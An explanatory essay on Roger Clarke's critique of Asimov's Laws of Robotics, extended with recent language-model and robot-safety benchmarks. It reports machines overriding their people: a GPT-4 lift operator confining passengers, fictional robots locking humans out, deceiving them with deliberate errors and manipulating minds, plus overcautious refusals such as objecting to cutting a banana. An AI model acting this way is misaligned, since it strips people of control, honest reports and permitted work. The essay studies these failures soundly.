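# Roger Clarke's critique of Asimov's Laws of Robotics as design rules for information technology

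## The Laws, the article and the question Clarke asked

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) gave the robots in his stories. They forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority. Many readers, including some engineers, came to treat the laws as a serious proposal for controlling intelligent machines. Roger Clarke, an Australian researcher in information systems, examined that proposal in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), a two-part article for the professional magazine *IEEE Computer*. He treated some 45 years of Asimov's robot fiction as one long test of the laws' design, and concluded that the design fails and that other sets of rules would fail too.

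### The Three Laws and their order

The Laws run as follows:

- The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being. It equally forbids the robot to let a human being come to harm "through inaction".
- The Second Law requires a robot to obey the orders that human beings give it, except any order that would conflict with the First Law.
- The Third Law requires a robot to "protect its own existence", but only where doing so conflicts with neither of the other two Laws.

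The exceptions in the Second and Third Laws create the ranking. Read literally, they make it strict, so a higher Law always overrides a lower one, however little is at stake under the higher Law.

In Clarke's reading, the Second Law makes robots the slaves of humans, and the First Law limits that slavery. A robot must refuse an order to hurt someone, must stop a programmed task if continuing would injure someone, and cannot serve as a tool or accomplice in assault, murder or suicide. The Third Law amounts to a weak survival instinct. A robot may defend itself against a human attacker only if it can do so without injuring the attacker, which would require a good deal of speed and dexterity. Because obedience ranks above survival, a human can apparently order a robot to stand still while someone dismantles it, or to destroy itself. The robot may first ask the human to confirm the order, but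 it must comply unless its destruction would harm a person.

Asimov grew up on science fiction in which people built robots and the robots destroyed them. By 1940, when he was 20, he was bored with that plot, and his boredom led him to these rules. He wanted robots that were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". In a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, a science news service, he wrote that a robot, like any other machine, should be "engineered to meet certain safety standards".

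Asimov's first robot story, "Strange Playfellow" (September 1940, later "Robbie"), featured a safe robot but didn't state any Laws. According to the *Laws of Robotics* entry in the online Encyclopedia of Science Fiction (SFE), Asimov credited John W. Campbell Jr, the editor of the magazine *Astounding*, with formulating them in a conversation in December 1940. Campbell thought the Laws were already implicit in the stories Asimov had brought him. The First Law appeared alone in "Liar!" (May 1941), and all three appeared together in "Runaround" (March 1942), in which a robot gets stuck between obeying an order and protecting itself. Clarke dates the Laws from the conversation and calls them the 1940 Laws.

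In the fiction, the manufacturers build the Laws so deeply into a robot's "positronic" brain that the robot physically cannot break them. This makes the Laws part of the machine rather than instructions to its owner or maker.

### Asimov's case for the Laws outside the fiction

Forty years later, Asimov defended the Laws as a guide to real machines. In *Isaac Asimov And The Three Laws* (1981), a short commentary for the home-computer magazine COMPUTE!, he noted that robots were "rapidly invading industry" and that books and articles on robotics often quoted his Laws seriously. He took no credit for foresight. He wrote that the Laws were "obvious from the start" because they apply to every tool that people use, and that he had merely put them into brief sentences.

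Asimov's example is a knife. It must first be safe to use, so it has a handle. It must also be effective, so it has a sharp edge, provided the edge is safe. Finally, it must last, so the cutler makes it of tough material that keeps its edge and does not snap, provided this doesn't interfere with safety or effectiveness. These requirements follow the order of the Three Laws, with effectiveness in place of obedience and durability in place of self-preservation. Asimov found the same order in the United States Constitution and in a sensible person's attitude to diet, exercise or work.

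As advice to toolmakers, this is hard to dispute. The ranking gives the maker a way to settle conflicts: if a sharper blade would endanger the cook, the maker should blunt it a little. But with a knife, the cutler applies the rule, deciding before anyone uses it how sharp the blade can be and what shape of handle will keep fingers off it. A robot under the Three Laws is both the tool and the one applying the rule. It has to recognise the finger, foresee the cut and decide whether slicing the bread is worth the risk, and it has to do this for every slice.

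Translating the Laws from robots to knives also leaves out a good deal. "Safe" now means safe for whoever holds the tool. A well-made handle protects an assailant's fingers as well as a cook's, but it doesn't protect the victim, whom the First Law also covers. Knives have no duty to rescue anyone, so the clause about inaction has no counterpart. Replacing obedience with sharpness also removes the problem of working out what an order means or whose order counts.

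The Constitution is the more revealing of Asimov's examples. According to Asimov, the delegates of 1787 wanted a document that would not expose Americans to tyranny, would respond to the people's needs, and would endure through amendment. Like the Three Laws, it is a short text of general rules that has to govern cases its drafters never saw. But its rules need interpretation, and judges and legislators have argued for two centuries about what they require. The Three Laws provide no courts to settle such arguments and no procedure for amending the text.

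People asked Asimov whether the Laws would actually govern robots once robots were versatile enough to choose among courses of behaviour. He answered yes, because the Laws are "the only way in which rational human beings can deal with robots", and added that human beings, sadly, are not always rational. He seems not to have noticed how far this was from the question, which was about a control system. His reason supports the Laws as aims for the people who design robots and live with them. Neither it nor his knife example shows whether a machine can store the Laws and act on them correctly.

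### Clarke's thought experiment

Clarke, whose background was in business computing, took up the question that Asimov had skipped. In 1993 he worked in the Department of Commerce at the Australian National University in Canberra. On his biographical page, *Roger Clarke* (2005), he describes early work on commercial application software and then, from 1988 to 1995, a research programme on systems that connect organisations, including electronic funds transfer, data interchange and smart cards. He had also published on expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a problem. But in *Contributions in the 'Artifical Intelligence' (AI) Space* (2025), an annotated list of his own papers, he notes that he has never been a practitioner in any aspect of AI. His background shows in the article, which discusses cash machines and warehouses as well as positronic brains.

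Clarke begins with a tribute to Asimov, who had died in April 1992. He then proposes to read the stories "not as literature but as a gedankenexperiment" (thought experiment), which he explains as "an exercise in thinking through the ramifications of a design". On this reading, Asimov specified a set of rules that should give reliable control over semi-autonomous machines, then spent decades testing them in his stories. Clarke asks whether such control is "likely or even possible in the real world".

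He therefore sorts incidents from Asimov's stories by the kind of difficulty they illustrate, ignoring the stories' literary merit and the order in which Asimov wrote them. The first part of the article deals with the Three Laws: the ambiguity of their words, the judgement a robot needs to apply them, the complexity that results, and the deadlock that follows when they conflict with equal force. It also covers the problems of checking that robots comply, keeping control over them, and adapting them as values change. The second part discusses the Zeroth Law, which Asimov placed above the others in 1985 to protect humanity as a whole, and a longer list of laws that Clarke found implicit in the stories. It ends with advice to people who build information systems.

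An invented case can show that a specification is faulty if it describes a possible situation in which following the specification gives a result its author did not want. Asimov's stories cannot show how often the Laws would fail, however, because he chose situations that would cause trouble. In a passage that Clarke quotes, Asimov says that the Laws had "just enough ambiguity" to provide the conflicts he needed for new stories, and that he always seemed able to find a new angle in their 61 words. His stories would therefore be full of failures whether the Laws failed every day or once in a century. Some of the failures may also owe more to the positronic brain, whose workings Asimov could arrange to suit the plot, than to the wording of the Laws.

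Clarke calls the Laws primarily a literary device and grants that it may seem unfair to Asimov to analyse them. He argues that the analysis is justified because the Laws had gained enough currency among roboticists and software developers to influence the course of robotics, "if only subconsciously". His one concrete example is Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, Unimate, in 1958. Engelberger traced his fascination with robots to Asimov's collection *I, Robot* and later invited Asimov to write the foreword to his robotics manual. This is good evidence that the stories inspired an engineer, but not that Unimate incorporated anything like the Laws.

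### Why an ordinary computer system counted as a robot

Most readers of *IEEE Computer* in 1993 had no prospect of programming a humanoid, so Clarke had to explain why the stories concerned them. He did so by defining a robot as a computer joined to devices that sense its surroundings and act on them. These parts need not share a body. A central processor in a safe place can direct sensors and motors scattered over a factory or a continent. In his view, robotics adds to computing the "complexity and persistence that artifact behaviour achieves, independent of human involvement".

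By that measure, much existing equipment qualified. Control systems for chemical plants and air conditioning already acted directly on the world, and so, in their way, did automated warehouses, computer-integrated manufacturing and just-in-time logistics. At the end of the article, Clarke adds traffic control and the networks that move money from shop tills. He even includes data-processing systems, arguing that they had become so embedded in organisations that operations staff could hardly question a machine's decisions. He concludes that many modern computer systems are "arguably robotic in nature already" and that their impact needed managing at once.

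The data-processing example stretches the definition, since such a system moves nothing. But like a robot's, its output takes effect without anyone being in a position to overrule it, and that is probably the property that matters for Clarke's purposes. The comparison has limits, though, because a warehouse controller of 1993 had no concept of a human being and never weighed one person's injury against another's. The hardest puzzles in Asimov could therefore arise only for the people who designed and ran it.

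### Built-in laws and design guidelines

In the second part of the article, Clarke distinguishes between two ways of using the laws, and much of his argument depends on this distinction. One is to try to embed a set of general laws in the machine, as Asimov's manufacturers do. The other is to treat the content of the laws as guidance for people at every stage of a system's life, from conception through design and testing to use and maintenance. Clarke's practical advice follows the second approach.

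The same rule can have quite different effects when it is built into a machine and when it guides a designer. Clarke points out that the Three Laws give no class of humans, not even a robot's owner, a special claim to protection or obedience. This is awkward in a machine, because any passer-by could countermand the owner's order, but it is rather useful in a guideline. Organisations usually shape their computer systems for their own benefit, and a designer who takes the Laws as a reminder will ask how the system affects everyone else, such as the staff who work with it or the customers whose records it holds.

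Both roles still require supervision. Clarke wants controls to ensure that any built-in laws are working at all times and that people follow the guidelines, with a second layer of controls to audit the first. He also wants the law to settle in advance who pays when a robot does harm. In most of Asimov's stories the manufacturer owns the robots, even when someone else uses them, so liability is easy to assign. Clarke found that the law on liability in most real jurisdictions was full of gaps and delays.

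Asimov's knife example illustrates the Three Laws as guidelines. His essay and Clarke's article are compatible to that extent, and a reader could accept everything Asimov says about knives while doubting that the Laws would work inside a robot.

### What the thesis claims

Near the end of the article, Clarke concludes that Asimov's stories, taken together, disprove the contention with which Asimov began. He writes that it is "not possible to reliably constrain the behavior of robots by devising and ...".

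In that sentence, Clarke presumably means that rules cannot do the job alone, and that rules built into the machine are the least trustworthy for it. If the sentence applied to all rules, it would also rule out guidelines such as professional standards and codes of ethics, and Clarke asks for better ones a few paragraphs earlier.

Even so, the sentence contains two claims of very different strength. The first is that the Three Laws do not give reliable control. The stories are direct evidence for this, since they show the Laws going wrong in particular cases. The second is that no other set of rules would do better. The stories cannot establish this by themselves, because a better specification might fix the problems that *I, Robot* describes.

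Clarke is inconsistent in how strongly he states the second claim. Earlier in the second part he says that some of the weaknesses are "probably inherent in any set of laws", and just after the thesis he says that many of them are "likely to be weaknesses in any robotic code of conduct". These statements are more modest than the thesis, because a code can have weaknesses and still hold often enough to be worth having. How often is enough depends on what "reliably" means, and Clarke gives no figure. The standard ought to be high for a strong machine working among people, as it is for a lift, and a high standard helps his case. But he still needs grounds for thinking that the faults lie in rules as such and not in Asimov's drafting. He is most likely to find those grounds in what any rule for a robot would share with the Three Laws. Someone has to put the rule into words, and the machine has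 to decide what the words cover and how much weight to give them in each case.

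## Interpreting and weighing the Laws: ambiguity, judgement and deadlock

Clarke starts with the terms used in the Laws. To obey the First Law, a robot has to tell people from machines and recognise or foresee an injury. The Second Law requires it to tell an order from a casual remark and work out what the speaker wanted. Asimov based stories on most of these difficulties.

### Harm, humans and orders

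The plot of "Liar!" depends on the meaning of "harm". A manufacturing accident produces a robot, Herbie, that can read minds. Herbie finds that disappointment hurts people, so he tells them what they want to hear, and the lies do more damage than the truth would have done. Clarke concludes that any robot aware of human feelings would have to count psychological injury as well as physical injury. A designer could avoid Herbie's mistake by limiting "harm" to bodily injury, but the First Law would then allow the robot to terrorise someone on request. Both definitions are reasonable readings of the First Law, but robots built to follow them would behave very differently.

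In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985) the trouble is with "human being". The people of the planet Solaria have given their robots a definition that depends on accent, so a visitor who speaks differently gets no protection. These robots aren't confused. They keep the First Law exactly, and somebody else has decided whom it covers. Two other robots in the novel see the danger and settle on "all members of the species, Homo sapiens". That is better, though Clarke doubts that it would stay clear once people have enough artificial parts and machines have enough human abilities. ("Humanity" as a whole, which the Zeroth Law protects, is harder still to define.)

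Orders can also go wrong because a robot interprets them differently from a person. In "Risk" (1955), a robot aboard an experimental spaceship has instructions to pull a control bar towards itself "firmly". It pulls with a robot's strength, bends the bar and ruins the experiment. People rarely misunderstand "firmly" because they have roughly similar strength. Clarke makes a similar point about the command to do absolutely nothing until called. A person would still eat, and would give up waiting once it was clear that the call could never come. A literal-minded robot might stand there while someone came to harm, and a burglar could disable a robot guard by telling it to wait. The First Law should override the order, but a robot that has stopped watching and listening won't notice that the First Law applies.

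Clarke thinks better definitions would not fix these problems, because the meaning of a phrase depends on both the context in which someone uses it and the context in which someone else reads it. A longer definition helps with the cases its author thought of, but it also adds new words for the robot to interpret. The robot therefore needs judgement even to find out what its rules are.

### Judging risks, numbers and people

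A robot needs judgement to apply the Laws. In Asimov's first robot story, Robbie snatches up the child Gloria at full speed to save her from a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. Under a literal reading of the First Law, he has injured a human being, but nobody would want him to do otherwise.

Robbie's choice is easy because one harm is trivial and the child who suffers it also benefits. Clarke raises the harder case of weighing a probable minor injury to one person against an unlikely but grave injury to another. Suppose a robot can prevent either a certain broken wrist or a one-in-a-thousand chance of a death. If it multiplies harm by probability, the two are equal when a death counts as a thousand times as bad as a broken wrist. The First Law contains no rule for multiplying them and no measure of how much worse a death is. Clarke finds Asimov's stories inconsistent on this question,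 and adds that the probabilities would usually be estimates made by a person or the robot.

The same difficulty arises when a robot must weigh one person's safety against that of several. The First Law as worded forbids a robot to injure a terrorist who is threatening a crowd. Asimov relaxes it in several of the stories, letting a robot hurt one person to save more. In one of them, the justification is that weighing people's talents or usefulness would take so long that the robot would be immobilised, "so we go by numbers". Counting people is quick, but it treats attackers and victims alike. Clarke points out that a robot might have to restrain someone acting in self-defence to protect the attacker, and that it would make a poor supervisor in a nursery or a prison.

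The Second Law also requires judgements about people. "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) raises the question of whether a robot must obey a child, an idiot, a criminal, or a decent and intelligent person who doesn't know what the order will lead to. The designers wanted discernment, which meant letting the robots decide who is fit to give orders. The robots decide to obey whoever is fittest by "mind, character, and knowledge", regardless of outward shape. Each then reaches the alarming conclusion that the fittest human being it knows is the other robot.

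### "Runaround" under strict and weighted priority

The story that introduced all three Laws depends on how strongly each Law influences the robot. On Mercury, two engineers send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool, near which there is something dangerous to robots. The order is casual and Speedy has an unusually strong instinct for self-protection, so he circles the pool, unable to go in or to leave.

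Strict priority among the Laws would prevent this deadlock. Obedience outranks self-preservation, so Speedy would walk straight into the danger however casual the request. But anyone could then destroy a robot with a careless order, perhaps before it had finished the errand.

Asimov used weighted priority instead. A toy formula, which is only an illustration and comes from neither Asimov nor Clarke, shows how the circle arises. Let the order pull Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength *w*. Let the danger repel him with strength *k*/*d*², where *d* is his distance from the pool in metres. Far away the order is stronger and he approaches. Close in the danger is stronger and he retreats. The two balance where

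*w* = *k*/*d*², which gives *d* = √(*k*/*w*).

With *k* = 100 and *w* = 1, he stops 10 metres from the pool. The formula fixes only his distance, so he can wander anywhere on a circle of that radius. A firmer order, with *w* = 4, shrinks the circle's radius to 5 metres, but he still has no selenium. If he needed to be within a metre of the pool to collect any, the order would have to be a hundred times as strong as the first.

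This depends on the repulsion growing without limit as he gets closer. If it levelled off at some maximum, a strong enough order would take him all the way, but an engineer would need to know that maximum, which the Laws don't specify. In the story, one of the men breaks the deadlock by walking into danger, which triggers the much stronger pull of the First Law.

Asimov's later novels add further weights. Active harm generally counts for more than harm through inaction, and on some planets the Third Law is stronger relative to the Second than it is on Earth. The robot also has to choose how fast to respond and how much force to use. Clarke remarks that a person trying to follow all this would need a rigorous mind and a good deal of composure, and might find it easier to defer to the robot. The text of the Laws is then a poor guide to what a robot will do, since most of the behaviour depends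 on weights that the text doesn't specify.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason against strict priority among the Laws, although an engineer might think it the safer choice. If the First Law requires a robot to minimise the probability that any human being comes to harm, the lower Laws never take effect, because some action is always available that would reduce that probability slightly. A robot following the Laws in order would never make the coffee it was asked for, because it could check the wiring instead, or stand at the foot of the stairs in case someone falls.

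A designer could make the robot useful again by letting it ignore risks below a threshold of, say, one in a million. But someone has to choose the number, and the robot's behaviour then changes abruptly at that point. A risk just above the threshold overrides even the most important order, while the robot ignores a risk just below it. Clarke had already noted that in many of the stories a robot can't act without some risk to a human, so to be useful it must judge how much risk to tolerate. Strict priority with a threshold therefore also requires weighing risks, though the designer does part of this in advance.

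### Deadlock and the random choice

A single Law is enough to cause a deadlock if two people are in equal danger or give contradictory orders of equal force. Asimov calls this "roblock" in his later novels, where one character claims that there is always a way to set up such a contradiction, however subtle the robot's brain. A robot may also fail to act in time because it keeps collecting information in the hope of a better plan.

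In the later novels, robots break the deadlock by choosing at random. If two courses of action seem exactly equal in the misery they would produce, the robot chooses one "in a completely unpredictable way and then follows that unquestioningly". Two identical robots may therefore do opposite things in identical circumstances, so passing a test is weaker evidence of how a robot will behave later. An investigator who reconstructed an accident might also see a different outcome. Clarke counts the need for arbitrary decisions among the reasons people who hand control to a robot may be unable to take it back.

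Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu built a physical version of the two-person case and described it in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014). One small wheeled robot was the rescuer, others stood in for humans, and part of the arena counted as a hole. The rescuer simulated each possible move, predicted the results for itself and the others, and chose the move with the best predicted outcome. It could save a "human" by driving across its path, which made the "human" swerve. This worked well with one "human" heading for the hole. With two, the rescuer often switched back and forth between them, and in 14 of the 33 trials it saved neither.

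The rescuer dithered because it kept comparing its options afresh and wasn't bound by its previous choice. Exact ties are rare in a real arena, but near ties are common, and small movements can repeatedly change which option is better. The robot lacked the second part of Asimov's remedy, which is to follow the choice unquestioningly. A fixed rule would work as well as a random one. The robot could go to the nearer person, or to the one on the left if the distances are equal, and not reconsider. This would keep it predictable, but it would also keep heading for the first person after that person had stepped out of danger. Deadlock looks like the easiest difficulty in this part of Clarke's article to engineer away, though the robot still has to judge whether two outcomes are equally bad.

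### Language models as readers of rules

For a long time, engineers had a simpler objection to the Three Laws. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall roboticists objecting in 2009 that the Laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Large language models have largely removed that obstacle, because a developer can now put rules in ordinary language at the start of a model's instructions and ask it whether a proposed action breaks them.

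A system that can read a rule may still have to choose how to interpret it. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the Three Laws and asked it to operate a lift. Earlier passengers had told it that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed unaware of this got in and insisted on going to the lobby, the model shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. Told later that some time had passed, it let them out on the ground that holding them longer risked doing more harm than good. This was a single conversation, so it doesn't show how often a model would act this way. Still, the result closely resembles Asimov's stories. The model understood the wording of the Laws but had to judge which harm mattered, and it first put the risk of infection ahead of the harm of confinement,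 then reversed that order.

He and colleagues separately measured disagreement over a different set of rules. They took 56 principles from the published constitution of Anthropic's Claude models and asked five open models whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each one. They used entropy as the measure, which is zero when all five models agree, about 0.72 when one dissents and about 0.97 when they split three to two. For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. That share was above 85% for a principle about recognising a right to equality and another about desiring only humanity's benefit. Some of this disagreement is probably about whether a principle applies at all, since most chatbot conversations have little to do with equality.

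Rewording the rules made judgements of compliance much more consistent. He and colleagues asked one model to judge compliance using 12 methods of interpretation borrowed from law, then revised five rules to bring the 12 verdicts together. "Discourage and oppose" torture and slavery became "not promote or condone" them, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Three of the five revisions similarly turned something like a duty into a prohibition. The First Law contains both a prohibition and a duty. If the pattern carries over, its ban on injuring people should be fairly easy to apply consistently, and its clause about inaction should cause most of the disagreement. But rewording can also change what a rule requires. A response that never mentions torture complies with the new rule but arguably breaks the old one. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgements need not match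 what the rule's author intended.

### Google DeepMind's robot constitutions

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the Three Laws directly. Their ASIMOV Benchmark, released in March 2025, draws on photographs of homes and offices, hospital injury reports and invented dilemmas. Each item pairs a situation with an instruction, such as leaving a freshly mopped school corridor without a warning sign. The researchers have a model classify whether the instruction breaks a given constitution, then compare its answer with human judgements of whether the instruction is undesirable.

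They ran the test in two modes. In the adversary mode, they told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow its constitution strictly. This was meant to separate the effect of the rules from that of the model's existing values. The scores below are the percentages of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers that agreed with people's.

| Rules given to the model | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
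| None | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| Three Laws | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| Four laws, including the Zeroth | 85.0 | 57.3 | about 71 |
| Three Laws after ten automatic amendments | 81.5 | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

In normal mode the rules make little difference. The Three Laws add 1.5 points to the model's score without rules, and the three-word constitution "Do no harm" does better than they do, at 86.3%. The model's answers evidently depend mostly on its own judgement of what people find acceptable. The adversary mode, which reverses the reader's values, is more informative, although the row without rules isn't a fair comparison there because the model had to answer a different question. The Three Laws lose 20 points in this mode because the reader has to supply the meaning of "harm". A rule such as staying inside a fence loses much less. The best constitution,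 which a model generated from images and then amended, loses only about 7 points, but it runs to 128 rules and nearly 300,000 characters, the length of a short book. Even with that constitution, the model disagrees with people in about one of every six or seven answers.

Clarke argued that a robot must use judgement in applying its rules, and these figures come close to measuring how much. They are also evidence against relying on carefully drafted general laws instead. Sermanet and colleagues had a model look for cases where a rule failed and amend the rule to cover them. This improved many constitutions but made the Three Laws worse. In a live demonstration, their system objected to cutting a banana because it was a fragile item, and to cutting an egg because it was a living thing. They regard the first objection as a failure of common sense and the second as a moral question on which people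 differ. They conclude that no constitution is perfect and that each needs a capable model to interpret it.

Later tests moved closer to physical action. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, introduced ASIMOV-2.0. Three leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for predicting how an action would change the risk was 74%, and the models recognised danger less well in video than in text. When asked to point to objects that a robot could safely handle, given its payload or type of gripper, they broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The robot in "Risk" made the same mistake when it understood the word "firmly" but misjudged what its own arm would do. The weakness may be temporary, since Jindal and colleagues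 trained a model on just 200 extra examples and got its violation rate below that of every major model they tested.

High scores on such tests would still leave part of the problem unresolved because of how researchers build the tests. Jindal and colleagues discarded scenarios on which their human raters disagreed. This is sensible in a benchmark, which needs right answers, but it removes the kind of cases that Asimov wrote about. A model that must answer yes or no also can't fall into the kind of deadlock that keeps Asimov's robot circling a pool. Cui, Zhao and colleagues argue in *EmbodiSafety* (2026) that tests of rule-following and binary judgements don't adequately show whether a model understands the hazards around it. Their benchmark combines 1,092 tasks set at a single moment with 540 that unfold over time.

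In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that Google DeepMind's model stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resumes work only when the area is clear. This is how the First Law is meant to work for a single, well-defined hazard. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) announced a further test, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. It measures whether a model directing a robot refuses unsafe actions, recognises when a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

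Models that read ordinary language have thus resolved much of the ambiguity Clarke described. They can interpret "harm" or "wait here" as people usually mean it, without having every word defined in advance. They haven't settled cases where competent readers differ, or established how many broken wrists are as bad as one death. Asking a person is often the best response to a vague order, and it counts in a model's favour in ASIMOV-Agentic, but it helps less when a robot sees two people heading for a hole.

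## What the Laws leave out, and what happens when laws are added

A robot could interpret the Three Laws as people would wish, never deadlock, and still be unsafe. Clarke found several problems in Asimov's stories that have little to do with wording. Someone has to check that the robot has the Laws, and the robot has to know enough to apply them. People may also need to take back control from the robot, or to change the Laws when their own values change.

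### Checking that the Laws are intact

A novelist can declare that every robot has the Laws, but a manufacturer would have to establish this for each machine, and again after every repair. Clarke takes his main example from "Little Lost Robot" (1947), in which people work for short periods near gamma radiation that does them little harm. Their robots keep rushing in to rescue them, so officials obtain some robots with only half of the First Law, which forbids them to injure a human being but doesn't require them to prevent harm.

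Without the clause about inaction, a robot could harm a person even though the ban on injury remains. It could drop a heavy weight towards someone, because it is quick and strong enough to catch the weight, so letting go does not yet injure anyone. Once the weight is falling, the robot is free to do nothing. The inaction clause had prevented this, but a reader would not see the need for it from the ban alone.

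Watching the robot wouldn't reveal much either, since it behaves like any other robot until someone is in danger. In "Evidence" (1946), a politician suspects that a rival candidate is a robot but cannot prove it from the rival's behaviour, because the Laws make a robot act much as a good person would. By the same reasoning, good behaviour cannot prove that a machine has the Laws. Inspectors could examine the program instead, but Clarke warns of trapdoors and Trojan horses, hidden code that lets someone bypass the controls. He also thinks nobody can devise an adequate test for a complex military system that must work against an enemy.

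The people around a machine can undermine it too. In "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), a wartime computer receives poor data and has too few experienced maintenance staff. Each of the managers responsible adjusts the data or the processing by intuition, without telling the others. An audit of the computer alone would have missed much of this.

### What a robot does not know

In *The Naked Sun* (1957), a person tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it, and the drinker dies of poisoning. Neither robot has knowingly harmed anyone, so neither has broken the First Law as robots can follow it. A character in the novel accuses roboticists of fraud for leaving the words "to its knowledge" out of the Law. Clarke adds a more ordinary case, in which a robot without first-aid training moves an accident victim and breaks the victim's spine.

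Adding the missing words would make the First Law more accurate but would not protect the person drinking the milk. The Law applies to each robot separately, but people want a guarantee about what all the robots do together. Designers could require robots to record what they put into food and to check one another's records. That would catch this murderer, but not one who carried the glass between two robots that shared no records. A rule against any action with an uncertain outcome would be safer still, but it would stop a robot from serving milk at all. Clarke concludes that laws must be part of a larger system with senses and reasoning good enough to apply them.

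### Taking back control and changing the Laws

The First Law lets a robot disobey orders. This protects people from malicious orders, but it also leaves the robot to decide when to obey. In "Reason" (1941), a robot shuts its human colleagues out of a control room on the grounds that it can hold an energy beam steadier than they can. If it is right, the First Law justifies this. The machines that run the world's economy in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) go further and make deliberate mistakes, so that people will believe they still have a role.

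Sometimes a machine should override its operator because it is better at the task. But the machine itself determines when it is better, and it may be wrong. In *Regulatory Alternatives for AI* (2019), Clarke cites the stall-prevention feature of the Boeing 737 MAX, which pilots could not in practice override. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed more than 300 people. Like a robot following the Three Laws, the software overrode people for the sake of safety, though it contained nothing like those Laws.

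Even if a robot applies its laws perfectly, those laws may become outdated. The Three Laws protect only humans, and a later society might want to protect animals, or intelligent beings from elsewhere. Clarke expected that designers would leave most of a machine's values implicit and scatter their effects across the system, which would prevent anyone from replacing them as a unit. He thought modifying old software for a new function was at least ten times as hard as writing new software for it. The manufacturers in Asimov's stories avoid the problem by leasing their robots and withdrawing them after 25 years at most.

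Clarke adds that robots would resist destruction under the Third Law. This seems doubtful, because by his own account a robot must let people dismantle it if ordered to. His objection is more plausible for robots on the planets in Asimov's later novels where the Third Law is unusually strong.

A developer can replace the text of a robot constitution written in ordinary language in minutes, but the Google DeepMind tests suggest that most of the values affecting a model's answers come from its training. Changing those values means retraining the model and then checking what else has changed, which is close to the difficulty Clarke had in mind.

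### The Zeroth Law

Under a literal First Law, a robot would have to protect one person even if that exposed everybody else to a deadly virus. Asimov himself addressed this problem in *Robots and Empire* (1985) by placing a Zeroth Law above the others. It forbids a robot to injure humanity or, through inaction, to let humanity come to harm, and the First Law gains an exception for cases where the two conflict.

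In the novel, the robots devise this law themselves. They notice that roboticists can change the effect of the Laws by changing the definition of a human being. One robot begins to ask whether robots might modify the Laws too, but deadlock stops it before it finishes the sentence.

Clarke thinks adding the Zeroth Law makes matters worse, partly because humanity is an abstraction. A roboticist in the novel asks whether the robot can point to humanity or see an injury to it. The robot replies that one might detect the hum of everyone's mental activity. Clarke takes this reply as a sign that such robots would become good at sophistry. He also notes that "humanity" can mean all individual people or something distinct from them, as "the State" can. A robot that protected humanity in the second sense might sacrifice a great many people for it.

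Probabilities are also harder to estimate for humanity than for individuals, and an error can reverse the robot's decision. Suppose a robot multiplies the number of deaths by their probability. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction counts as eight deaths, so the robot should kill one person to remove it. If the risk is really one in a hundred billion, it counts as only 0.08 of a death, and the killing is indefensible. Nobody could check an estimate that fine. If protecting humanity took strict priority, the robot would not need the calculation, because any risk to humanity would override the First Law.

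The Zeroth Law also changes the relation between robots and people. The robots adopt it because they believe they can handle the problems it raises better than anyone else. One telepathic robot manipulates people's minds, and Clarke points out that the Laws would let it erase their knowledge of this ability because knowing would distress them. The robots finally decide that choosing among humans is not enough and that "we must be able to shape", and humanity becomes comfortable and stagnates.

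Clarke uses the Zeroth Law to show how much an attractive addition can change, but he does not say that it must end this way. He admits that some of these questions belong more to metaphysics than to the computing of his day. The Google DeepMind tests modestly support his point, since adding the Zeroth Law lowered the model's score in the adversary mode by nearly 8 points, though it hardly changed the normal score.

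### Clarke's extended set

Even four laws don't explain how Asimov's robots behave, because the stories rely on rules he never stated. Clarke wrote these rules out and combined them with the existing laws.

| Law | What it requires | Gap it fills |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Law | A robot may do something only while the Laws govern what it does. | The other laws do not stop a robot whose Laws are missing or damaged. |
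| Law Zero | A robot may not injure humanity or, through inaction, let it come to harm. | The original First Law protects only individuals. |
| Law One | A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm, unless this would violate a higher law. | The original First Law allows no exception for the sake of humanity. |
| Law Two | A robot must obey human beings and then supervising robots, except where a higher law conflicts. | The original Second Law gives robots no authority over other robots. |
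| Law Three | A robot must protect a supervising robot and then itself, except where a higher law conflicts. | The original Third Law does not protect a robot on which others depend. |
| Law Four | A robot must perform its programmed duties, except where a higher law conflicts. | A robot without orders would have nothing to do. |
| Procreation Law | A robot may not help to design or make a robot unless the new robot's actions are subject to the Laws. | Robots could otherwise build robots without Laws. |

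The Meta-Law comes from a claim in Asimov's first robot story that a robot would stop working long before its First Law could fail. Clarke reasons that this would require a controller, a kind of conscience, that detects a possible breach and then reports it or shuts the robot down. He doubts that this is feasible and points out that robots would still depend on others to design and maintain them.

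Because of the rules about supervising robots, a person doesn't have to tell each robot to obey its supervisor or specify how far that obedience goes. But the rules also create a chain of command among robots, which raises the political question of who can overrule the robot at the top. Clarke compares this with democratic government, in which even the most senior authority is subject to review by another.

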